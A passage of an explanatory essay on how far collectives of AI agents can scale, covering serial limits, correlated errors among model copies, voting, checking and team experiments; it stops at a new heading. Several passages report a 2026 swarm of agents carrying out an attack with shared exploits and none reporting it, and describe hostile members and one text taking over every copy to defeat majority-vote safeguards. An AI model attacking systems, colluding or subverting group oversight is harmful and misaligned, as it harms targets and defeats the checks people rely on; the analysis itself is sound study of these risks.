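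Reorganizing a task can also shorten its longest chain of dependent steps. For example, adding up 1,024 numbers by keeping a running total takes 1,023 additions in a row. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds of parallel additions. The total number of additions is the same, but the longest chain is about a hundred times shorter. Amdahl's law holds for both methods, but it can't be used to tell whether a better method exists.

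Complexity theory gives good reasons to think that some problems cannot be solved much faster by dividing the work among agents, so even a superintelligent agent would probably have to wait for some answers. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that these inherently serial problems include predicting certain physical systems and cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update in rounds, each according to the current state of its neighbours. For some rules, nobody knows a way to find the state after a million rounds that is much faster than computing every round in order.

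Most practical goals are more flexible than that. A company that wants a better battery doesn't need to know exactly how one mixture of chemicals will behave, and can look for a material that is easier to predict or quicker to test. Petkov's argument therefore overstates the limit on intelligence, but it is a good reason not to expect much from adding agents alone, because a thousand extra copies that follow the same plan still have the same longest chain of dependent steps. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, suggests that how well agents can divide machine-learning research may depend on the structure of the problems, while Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that technology can also increase how much research effort can be used at once.

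A large collective could have many agents look for a better plan, and only one would have to succeed. This works well if the agents think of different plans. But if they are copies of a model that tends to overlook a particular shortcut, a million of them may all overlook it.

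## Shared errors, and who checks the work

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes because they have the same weights. Two copies differ only in the text in their context windows and in the randomness with which a model usually picks each token. A question that misleads one copy will probably mislead most of the others, often in the same way.

Anthropic found that copies of a model behave alike even when they are free to do almost anything. In one experiment, 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They soon wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second, and the system became nearly useless because the whole group did this at once. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic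 expects agents to vary more in ordinary use, where they have different contexts and run on different models.

### Why voting helps less than it should

An obvious remedy is to ask many agents and take a vote. The mathematical case for this goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the theorem for an odd number of people who vote independently on two options, each with the same chance, above one half, of being right. As the group grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

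Copies of a model break the assumption of independence. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If each copy independently had a 60% chance of getting each question right, a majority vote among a million copies would almost always be right. But if every copy gives the same answer to each question, the million copies will vote unanimously and still be right only 60% of the time.

Copies of a real model share some errors but not others. A vote among many copies picks their most common answer, so it removes random slips but leaves shared misconceptions in place. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found that votes among repeated answers from one model stopped improving after about eight answers. On 30 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, voting with 32 answers per problem scored only 43.3%.

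A formula from survey statistics converts correlated judgements into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number of judgements = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The correlation between two agents' errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always fail on the same questions. Averaging the judgements of N agents gives a result with 1/N of the variance of a single judgement if the judgements are independent. Correlation makes that variance 1 + (N − 1)ρ times larger, so the N judgements are as informative as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones.

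| Correlation between errors | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, a hundred agents are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones. Adding more agents can't raise this effective number above 1/ρ, which is 5 here. The two higher correlations in the table come from real tests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine different models, and Liu found 0.68 between repeated answers from the same model.

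### How much different models have in common

Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that the majority vote of nine independent models with the same individual weaknesses would have been right about 94% of the time.

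All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Ambiguous sentences don't explain this, because even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent models. Kohli estimated that ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent people, though the comparison favours people because the answer key was their own majority view.

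Newer and better models are more accurate but not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation between top models from different companies was 0.42, compared with 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Some of this correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key, because accurate models would all be marked wrong on those questions.

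Earlier studies had found the same trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, and the overlap was greater for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

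The easiest ways to make agents differ do little to make their errors independent. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the answer choices or adding more randomness left Kohli's nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Asking them to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.9, perhaps because similar reasoning leads to similar mistakes.

Changing how a model is trained helped slightly at best. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models and found that the average correlation between their errors fell from 0.17 to 0.15. They also trained two versions of one model that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. These two models' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models. But the researchers didn't train any of the models to differ from one another,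 so the results can't show what training for diversity would achieve.

Mixing models works better. Liu found that the correlation fell from 0.68 within one model to 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between families. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared mixtures of models with "personas", which are instructions such as "You are a careful logician". Groups of up to 16 agents voted on seven sets of questions:

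| Group | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 16 | 65.5% |
| One model with different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Three different models | 4 | 71.5% |
| Three models with different personas | 2 | 76.9% |

Personas alone added half a point, but they added more than five points once the models differed too. All three models were small. The figure for identical agents is an average over the three, so the mixture beat its average member by a wide margin but did not necessarily beat its best one.

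A group can also become more independent but less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's vote was right 91.5% of the time, below the 93.3% of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Adding models helps when they are both different and accurate enough.

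### When a right answer can be recognised

A group often produces the right answer but can't identify it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions about law. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority vote scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, but a reliable way of recognising them would have raised the group's score far more than adding another 15 voters.

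Some tasks come with a checker that can recognise a correct answer. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001, that chance is 63% for 1,000 attempts and nearly 100% for 10,000. Voting would not help here, because only about one attempt in a thousand would give the right answer.

Formal proof is close to the ideal case. An agent writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. The program will accept a correct proof even from an unreliable agent, and a failed attempt wastes only computing power. A group can also divide a long proof into smaller statements, called lemmas. Once these statements are fixed, their proofs are certain to fit together, which removes much of the difficulty of merging.

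Genewein and colleagues mention recent results of this kind, including a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers and a batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

Even with a perfect checker, extra attempts don't help if no copy can find the answer. Suppose the success rate of 0.001 is an average over many problems, where each attempt has a 1% chance on a tenth of them and no chance on the rest. A thousand attempts per problem would then solve 10% instead of 63%, and a million would do no better. Qi and colleagues' results with algebra proofs look somewhat like this, since 128 agents solved only slightly more of the easier problems than 16 did.

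The checker also has to be more reliable when right answers are rarer. Suppose it accepts 1% of wrong answers, and again one attempt in a thousand is right. Out of 1,000 attempts, about one right answer and ten wrong ones will pass, so an accepted answer has only a 9% chance of being right. Making more attempts doesn't improve that chance, because the numbers of right and wrong answers that pass grow in the same proportion.

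A program can pass every software test and still fail on a case that nobody thought to test. Comparing programs can add some evidence that they are correct. Liu ran programs written by different models on the same inputs and counted identical outputs as agreement. When all the programs agreed, they passed hidden tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when they disagreed.

### The evaluation problem

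Many important judgements, such as whether a line of research is promising or a company's strategy is wise, can't be tested by running a program, and the real outcome may take years to appear. Genewein and colleagues call a version of this the "evaluation problem" and warn that self-improving AI systems might stall or quickly get worse if evaluation methods can't keep up.

The usual substitute is to have another model judge the work, which reintroduces shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judge overrated weaker models because it accepted mistakes it also made, and underrated stronger ones because it gave no credit for right answers to questions it had got wrong.

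A collective that relies on such judges could reject the answers that go beyond what its members know. The test was harder than real review, though, because the judge compared only final answers. A reviewer can revise its judgment after reading a good argument, and checking an argument is often easier than finding it.

Genewein and colleagues mention iterated amplification, proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, as a possible way around this. The method repeatedly breaks a hard task into smaller ones, so that weaker models can together do what none could do alone. It is most promising when the quality of the whole depends on parts that can be judged separately. It helps less with a research plan whose steps are all sensible but whose goal isn't worth pursuing.

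### How one mistake reaches the whole group

When agents build on each other's work, a mistake can spread long before anyone checks it. Suppose an agent writes in the group's shared notes that a program stores times in local time, when it uses universal time. Ten other agents read the note and write code that depends on it. A later agent finds that all ten pieces of code agree, which looks like strong evidence, but they all rely on the same note. A store that ranks messages by how often agents cite them, like the one in ScaleMAS, would also rank the mistaken note higher.

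Agents readily adopt what others post. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that carried out an attack in 2026. The agents used exploits that others had shared on a message board, and there is no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the swarm. A shared board can spread a bad decision in the same way, though this case didn't involve a factual error, since the exploits worked.

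Discussion can make the problem worse because agents tend to move towards the common answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had up to 30 copies of a small model answer questions, read each other's answers and revise their own twice. On hard arithmetic problems, the final answers of 30 debating agents were only as varied as those of 1.8 independent agents. When each agent reread only its own answer, the figure was about 6.

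Although the agents' answers became less varied during debate, more agents switched to a right answer than away from one. Accuracy rose from 10% to about 26% with debate, but it rose to about 28% when agents simply reviewed their own answers. The improvement therefore seems to have come from making a second attempt, and debate used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective agent. A group of agents can also suppress the truth when only one of them knows it, as in Anthropic's hidden-profile test.

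Reviewers that are copies of the author may share its blind spots and so miss the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of errors. Three independent reviewers would together miss only 0.8%. But if no copy can detect 10% of all errors, three copies will miss about 10%, and adding more copies can't bring that below 10%.

Liu's results suggest that a reviewer should solve the problem before it sees the proposed answer. One model, Qwen3-235B, wrote 12 solutions to each of the 30 AIME problems. When it scored its own solutions and chose the best, it got 30.0%, below the 36.7% from a simple vote among them. Liu then had four models, including Qwen3-235B, each solve the problem separately, and chose the solution that matched their most common answer. This raised the score to 56.7%, the highest possible with those solutions.

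Part of this gain probably came from including reviewers that were better at math. But in a separate comparison of panels with equally accurate members, panels of different models still beat panels of one repeated model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on the AIME. Independent review helped less on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 35.9%, while a perfect choice among the solutions would have scored 53.0%. On 3% of those questions, all four models gave the same wrong answer, for example because each had reported a quantity in the usual textbook unit. A system that relies on agreement among these models could not have caught those mistakes.

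A check that doesn't use a language model is therefore especially valuable. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) mentions a system that calls a logic program when five models split 3–2. The extra check is used where one vote could change the result, but it would miss cases where all five models are wrong. A group could also check a small random sample of its unanimous decisions, which would at least show roughly how often those decisions were wrong.

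### Unreliable and hostile members

So far, we have assumed that all the agents are trying to help. But a faulty agent may keep reporting a job as finished when it isn't, and a hostile one may lie only when it matters. Both are more dangerous than an agent that makes random mistakes, because their errors don't average out.

In an Anthropic test, an agent had to choose a route using reports from four sources, one of which lied. Nobody told the agent that a source might lie, but the reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. Claude Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85% of the time however often the source lied, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Mythos 5 apparently used the contradictions to work out which sources to trust. That would be much harder if the lying source were the only one reporting an important fact.

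Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how to defend large groups against hostile members and "persuasion cascades", in which persuaded agents persuade others. Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of the problem since the early 1980s. In the standard case, computers can reliably agree on a decision if fewer than a third of them are faulty, however the faulty ones behave.

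Copies of one model could break this rule, because an attacker who finds a text that takes over one copy can probably use it to take over every other copy that reads it. All the members of a group of a thousand copies could then become hostile and defeat any safeguard that depends on a majority vote.

The best protection is again a check that doesn't depend on who did the work. A hostile agent can waste a proof checker's computing time but can't get a false lemma accepted. Tests and restricted permissions give weaker protection of the same kind. Where no such check exists, a group of agents must rely on reputation and independent sources, as people do. Anthropic points out that agents mostly have no reputation to lose and no colleague who will remember what they did.

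### Collective stupidity and the case for diversity

In March 2026, the network scientist Petter Holme replied to Evans and colleagues in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. Holme accepts that groups can be intelligent but argues that they can also be stupid, and gives the falling returns from academic research as an example. Collective intelligence produced humanity's present knowledge, which people then fed into AI. Holme raises the possibility that collective intelligence and collective stupidity now roughly cancel out, in which case neither people nor AI agents would get much further, however many worked together.

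Holme offers this only as a possibility. Falling returns in science could come from a shortage of easy discoveries rather than from stupidity. But the measurements of shared errors give the argument some support, since they show one way a group can grow without becoming wiser. Holme also warns against drawing conclusions about AI agents from human society at all, because commercial pressure may soon make the agents very unlike people.

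Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that AI copies are currently far less diverse than people, and calls this a severe limitation. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But neural networks are much easier to change than brains. Developers could fine-tune each agent differently and let it keep learning from its own work, so teams of AI agents might eventually become more diverse than human teams.

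It seems possible to build agents that make different mistakes, although current methods are a long way from it. Giving agents different seeds and personas hardly changes their mistakes, and even models from competing companies make many of the same ones, perhaps because they learned from much of the same text. Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four*, favour a more thorough approach suggested by the AI company Thinking Machines, in which AIs develop in different places with different values and purposes.

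Diversity also makes agents more expensive to run, because copies of one model can share each read of its weights from memory, while fully different models can't. Small changes to a shared model would be cheaper, but may leave more of its blind spots in place. The group also has to preserve the unusual ideas its members produce. When Azhar and Warren blended answers from several models, only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from just one of the models survived.

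## What experiments show about adding more agents

Communication, waiting and shared errors all reduce what each extra agent contributes, but only experiments can show by how much. The results are easy to misread because adding agents can change how long a task takes, what each result costs, and how hard a problem the group can solve. Suppose one agent finishes a job in ten hours for $100, and four agents finish it in five hours for $200. Since one agent could do the job alone, this result doesn't show that the group can solve harder problems.

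A collective of agents could be very useful just by saving time. But to outperform the best human organisations on almost all tasks, it would probably also have to solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, however long they worked.

### Small teams with equal budgets

Kim and colleagues, a group of researchers at Google and MIT, compared 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. They used nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All nine are well behind today's best. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

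- Independent agents worked separately, and the system strung their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- Peers debated with each other until they reached a consensus.
- A coordinator gave instructions to workers and checked their results.
- A hybrid team had a coordinator, but its workers could also message each other.

Every set-up had the same tools, instructions and budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. Teams had to split this budget, so each agent in a team of four had about 1,200 tokens, or 900 words. This meant a team couldn't win just by using more computing power. But the budget is small compared with the 100,000 tokens or more that GPT-5 used on one-hour software tasks in METR's tests. A few hundred tokens of instructions matter much less in a task of that size.

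The table gives the average success rates for three of the set-ups, starting with the tasks that single agents found hardest:

| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Coordinator with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
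| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |

Across all the tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than single agents at financial analysis, while teams of independent agents did 70.0% worse at crafting. Teams of peers had the best scores for web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%). For software repair and command-line work, each set-up attempted only 20 tasks, so small differences there could easily be noise.

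Records of the agents' work help explain why teams with a coordinator did so well at financial analysis and so badly at crafting. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings, and a third company operations. The coordinator then had more material to combine than a single agent could have gathered in the same number of steps.

To craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A team with a coordinator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe takes no time, and every agent could already see the inventory, so two of the three agents had nothing useful to do.

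Teams with a coordinator did 50.3% worse than single agents at crafting, and much of that loss probably came from splitting a task that should have been left whole. A coordinator free to do the job alone could have avoided most of it. Independent agents did 70.0% worse, which must have another cause, since they had no coordinator to split the task. Each had only a share of the budget, and their answers were never compared. The gain in financial analysis is better evidence of what teams can do, because the equal budget means it didn't come from the team simply doing more reasoning.

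### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts success from the model, the task and the kind of team. One part of it describes how the benefit of a larger team depends on the score of a single agent:

effect of a larger team = 0.040 − 0.236 × P

P is the single agent's score on the task, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect becomes negative when P exceeds 0.17, or a score of about 45%. Above that score, extra agents rarely help, probably because a strong single agent leaves little room for improvement, while coordinating a team still adds overhead.

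The table roughly fits this rule. Single agents scored above 45% on the last three tasks, and no team with a coordinator beat them. The rule also held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and command-line work.

However, the evidence for the exact threshold is weak. The 0.040 in the formula could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155, which would move the threshold a long way in either direction. The study also used only six sets of tasks. The Minecraft tasks have a high single-agent score and consist of steps that must happen in order, and either could explain why teams did so badly at them.

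Kim and colleagues checked whether their results would hold if they treated scores from the same set of tasks as related instead of independent. The term behind the threshold did not clearly hold, and they describe it as a directional pattern. The clearest remaining effect was that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do better on. This is unsurprising, and it doesn't imply that extra agents stop helping at any particular score.

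The whole formula is better at choosing between kinds of team than at predicting their scores. It picked the best set-up in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. But it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, and it predicted scores poorly for a new set of tasks.

If the threshold is roughly right, better models will make teams less useful for any given task, because a single agent will eventually score well above 45%. This matters less for superintelligence, since a collective meant to outdo human organisations would work on problems that single agents nearly always fail. In this study, a single agent could do even the hardest tasks about a third of the time.

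### Errors with and without a coordinator

Independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with a coordinator amplified them by 4.4. Hybrid teams and teams of peers were in between, at 5.1 and 7.8. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to checking. A coordinator reads each worker's result before combining it with the others, so it may catch mistakes that would otherwise reach the final answer.

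These factors are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work came from failures between agents. They don't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often, and the failure rates differed much less. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of the time, teams with a coordinator 53.7% and independent teams 63.0%, or about 1.2 times as often as single agents.

The independent agents also had an unusually bad way of combining their work. A vote or a test might have removed many of the same errors without a coordinator. The comparison is good evidence that a group needs some check, but it doesn't show that the check has to be a coordinator.

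Checking made the answers more accurate. Teams that used a coordinator or debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where the answers are numbers that are easy to verify. Yet teams with a coordinator didn't complete more tasks overall than single agents, probably because the overhead of coordination offset most of the gain from checking. The extra channels in hybrid teams also caused problems. Misunderstood messages and conflicts over who should do what occurred at a rate of 12.4% in these teams, compared with 1.8% in teams with only a coordinator.

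### Nine agents, and what a success costs

Most of these teams had no more than four agents. In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues used two Gemini models to test teams of three, five, seven and nine. Teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, teams of peers did best at a smaller size, and teams with a coordinator improved little when workers were added beyond five agents.

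The researchers conclude that beyond three or four agents, each agent has too few tokens left for its own reasoning, and they call this a hard ceiling. But the ceiling depends on the fixed budget. If nine agents share 4,800 tokens, each gets about 530, so they would probably do poorly. An operator who adds agents to a large project would normally buy more tokens as well. The study is a useful guide to dividing a fixed amount of work among agents, but it doesn't show what happens when each new agent comes with its own budget.

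Teams also used more tokens per success. A single agent had 1.6 times as many successes per token as independent agents, 3.1 times as many as a team with a coordinator and 5.0 times as many as a hybrid team. The equal budgets presumably covered only the agents' reasoning, not everything they read and wrote.

Mixing strong and weak models can lower the cost, but it isn't obvious which agents should get the strong model. In web research, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers mattered more than a strong coordinator. With Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator with strong workers scored 42%, while an all-strong team scored only 32%. Lin came to almost the opposite conclusion from Cursor's database project, where cheap workers did well under a strong planner. But the tasks were very different. Workers doing web research have to recognise the right fact themselves, whereas in the database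 project a good plan had already settled many of the hard questions before the workers started.

### What ten times as many agents are worth

Another way to measure a team is to fix the quality of the result and count the tokens the team needs to reach it. The philosopher Toby Ord did this in *Swarm Scaling*, a 2026 post. Ord sees swarms as a new form of "inference scaling", which means improving a model's results by using more computing power while it works on a task rather than during training. The usual form is to let one model think for longer.

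In Ord's example, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many total tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each agent in the swarm therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and since they worked at the same time, the swarm could in theory finish in about half the time.

This fits the rule that N agents achieve as much as one agent working N^λ times as long. Suppose one agent needs T tokens for a task. To match it, each of N agents needs T/N^λ tokens, which gives:

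time taken = (time for one agent) / N^λ

total tokens = T × N^(1−λ)

With λ = 0.5 and four agents, N^λ is 2, so the swarm takes half as long as a single agent and uses twice as many tokens (2T). Ord finds that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. Since 10^0.5 is about 3.2 and 10^0.7 is about 5, λ is roughly between 0.5 and 0.7.

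The difference between those two values is small for a few agents but enormous for a large collective:

| Agents | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 | Total tokens if λ = 0.5 | Speed-up if λ = 0.7 | Total tokens if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 times | 2 times | 2.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 5 times | 2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 10 times | 25 times | 4 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 100 times | 630 times | 16 times |
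| 1 million | 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 15,800 times | 63 times |

If λ is 0.5, a hundred agents could finish a year's work in about five weeks, for ten times the price. A company might pay that to beat a competitor, but it would waste money on a job that isn't urgent. Ord gives speed as the reason to use a swarm.

The bottom rows are much less certain than the top ones, because a swarm of four is very little evidence about a million agents and the rule ignores steps that have to happen in order. If 5% of a task is serial, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of 20. With λ = 0.5, the rule predicts a larger speed-up than the law allows once there are more than about 360 agents. The rule may still describe smaller groups fairly well.

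A single λ also can't describe every task. If four agents share one agent's token budget, a λ of 0.5 implies that they will do only as well as a single agent with half the tokens. That could explain the many small losses Kim and colleagues measured. But on an equal budget, their teams did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which would require a λ above 1. Their losses at crafting were also too large for the rule to be much use there. Ord's range is therefore best read as an average for tasks that divide reasonably well.

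Clark compares the shortfall to what economists call "stepping on toes", in which people working on the same problem partly get in each other's way. Swarms seem to behave much like human teams in this respect. Ord had hoped that λ would be lower for AI agents, because a high value makes an intelligence explosion more likely.

A swarm's extra cost also falls as tokens get cheaper. Andrew Ng, in *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster*, argues that falling prices make it worthwhile to use many more tokens, and that running agents in parallel allows this without making users wait longer. If the price of a given amount of AI work falls fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues cautiously forecast, a hundred agents with λ = 0.5 would cost as much in 20 months as one agent costs now. Ng also expects the number of agents that can usefully work in parallel to be very high, but gives no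 measurements to support this.

### Faster or smarter

Naam argues that parallel agents are much better at speeding up work than at making AI more intelligent, by which he means able to solve harder problems. In experiments, the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows, and may stop altogether. Unless researchers find much better ways to divide problems among agents, he finds it hard to imagine even billions of copies of today's models making one breakthrough after another on the hardest problems.

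Naam compares curves from experiments with the curves assumed in predictions of an intelligence explosion. Every curve counts the gain from using ten agents instead of one as one unit. The experimental curves are already much lower than the assumed ones at 100 agents, and they are lower by orders of magnitude when extended to a billion agents.

A gap of that size can come almost entirely from the shape of the curve. Suppose that a group's score on hard problems rises by the same amount each time the number of agents grows tenfold. A billion agents are nine such steps away from one agent, so they gain nine units. If the gain instead grows in proportion to N^λ, the result is completely different:

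| Agents | Equal gain for every tenfold increase | Gain grows as N^0.5 | Gain grows as N^0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 1 million | 6 | 460 | 4,000 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 14,600 | 497,000 |

The curves differ by a factor of two or three at 100 agents, which a noisy experiment could easily miss, and by a factor of more than a thousand at a billion. Extrapolating from 100 agents to a billion means scaling up by a factor of ten million, so the forecast depends mainly on which curve the forecaster chooses.

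The curves may also be compatible. N^λ usually describes how much work a group does, while the experiments on hard problems measure how well it scores. AI models often need about ten times as much computing power for each further step in their scores. If the same holds for swarms, a swarm could do a thousand times as much work as one agent and gain only three steps. Ord could then be right about the amount of work and Naam about the difficulty of the problems.

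The available experiments cover only a small part of the range:

| Source | Number of agents | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Mostly up to 4, at most 9 | Success on a fixed budget, and successes per token |
| Ord | 4 in the example | Tokens needed to match one agent, and the time this could save |
| Qi and colleagues | Up to 128 | Share of problems solved |
| Naam | Charts for 100 and 1 billion | Gain on harder problems |

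Qi and colleagues' tests of ScaleMAS show both patterns. Gains on algebra proofs nearly stopped after 16 agents, while the search for contradictions kept improving up to 128. For the proofs, even a prediction of equal gains for each tenfold increase in agents would have been too optimistic. But none of these groups came close to a million agents, and a much larger group might organise itself in ways that a small one can't. Naam admits that he has less experimental data than he would like and plans to revise the conclusion as more arrives. He also makes predictions about newly released data from Anthropic, which he treats as a natural experiment.

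So the billion-agent chart is a poor forecast, but it is an effective criticism of assuming that N^λ will hold over the same range. People who expect very large gains should bear the burden of proof, because their prediction depends on the curve continuing to rise.

Naam's distinction between speed and ability is also not always clear. If one agent would need a thousand years to solve a problem, for practical purposes it can't solve it. A swarm that works a thousand times as fast could solve it in a year, and most people would call that a new ability. The distinction matters most when the agent lacks a necessary idea and more work wouldn't help, because a swarm of copies may then only get stuck sooner.

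*SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026) describes a paper by Pal, Wang and Buehler that compared agents in a shared world with agents that had no connection to each other. Some agents became explorers, builders or maintainers, though nobody assigned them roles. Sharing a world helped most when the agents had to build and maintain a range of technologies, and less when the goal was to find one record-breaking object. Chai's simulated swarms were similar in one respect, since extra agents sped up covering the possible steps much more than finding the best recipe.

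Human organisations often depend on this kind of breadth. Most components of Bostrom's space shuttle, for example, don't require a genius. A collective of agents could therefore outperform a human organisation at large projects even if it were no better than one of its agents at the hardest problem. That alone would not make it superintelligent, but it could get much closer to superintelligence than the tests of hard problems suggest.

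### Whether the returns will improve

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, read Ord's figures more optimistically. He expects the returns from adding agents to increase as people learn to coordinate them productively. He cites the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example of agents achieving more together than they would separately.

Better coordination can help. Lin reports that Cursor's redesigned swarm reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost. A better design can improve a swarm in two ways, with very different effects on large groups. It might make a swarm of any size twice as productive. With λ = 0.5, a million agents would then do 2,000 times the work of one agent instead of 1,000 times, and ten times as many agents would still do only about three times as much work. Or it might help larger groups more than smaller ones, which would raise λ.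 Going from 0.5 to 0.7 would increase the work of a million agents from 1,000 times that of one agent to 15,800 times.

Clark's prediction requires the second kind of improvement. Cursor's swarm suggests that this is possible, because merge conflicts grew faster and faster in the old design and the new one kept them under control. But to measure the effect on λ, someone would have to run both designs with several numbers of agents and compare how their results change.

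The existing results come mostly from models that weren't trained to work together, so they may underestimate what trained teams could do. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) explains how to train agents to communicate with each other. Its example takes about five hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and costs roughly $50, so many people will be able to look for improvements this way. But training agents to communicate better can't remove steps that have to happen in order.

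The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, has a different objection. He isn't sure how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving so steadily. His doubt is a good reason not to treat Naam's argument as a prediction that AI progress will stall. But it does little to support collectives as a separate route to superintelligence, because the improvement Smith describes comes from better models and would happen without swarms.

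The value of adding agents also depends on how capable the underlying model is. Extra attempts are useless while no copy can solve a problem, but they become valuable once a copy succeeds even occasionally, provided there is a reliable way to check the answers. When a single agent usually succeeds, more agents add little except speed. For many hard problems, using many agents may therefore help most for a limited time, after one model can solve them occasionally and before the next can usually solve them alone.

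## The largest groups of agents so far

Developers have run groups of a thousand, ten thousand and two million agents, far more than the 128 in the largest ScaleMAS test. But the size of a group can mean the number of agents on the same system, the number that read and answer each other, or the number whose work depends on what the others produce. For example, an office tower may hold 5,000 people, of whom 500 email each other and 50 are building the same product.

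The number of agents present is the easiest measure to raise and the least informative. Li, Li and colleagues point out in *Superminds Test* (2026) that n agents that never read each other's work are equivalent to n agents working separately, however capable each one is.

### Two million agents without a common task

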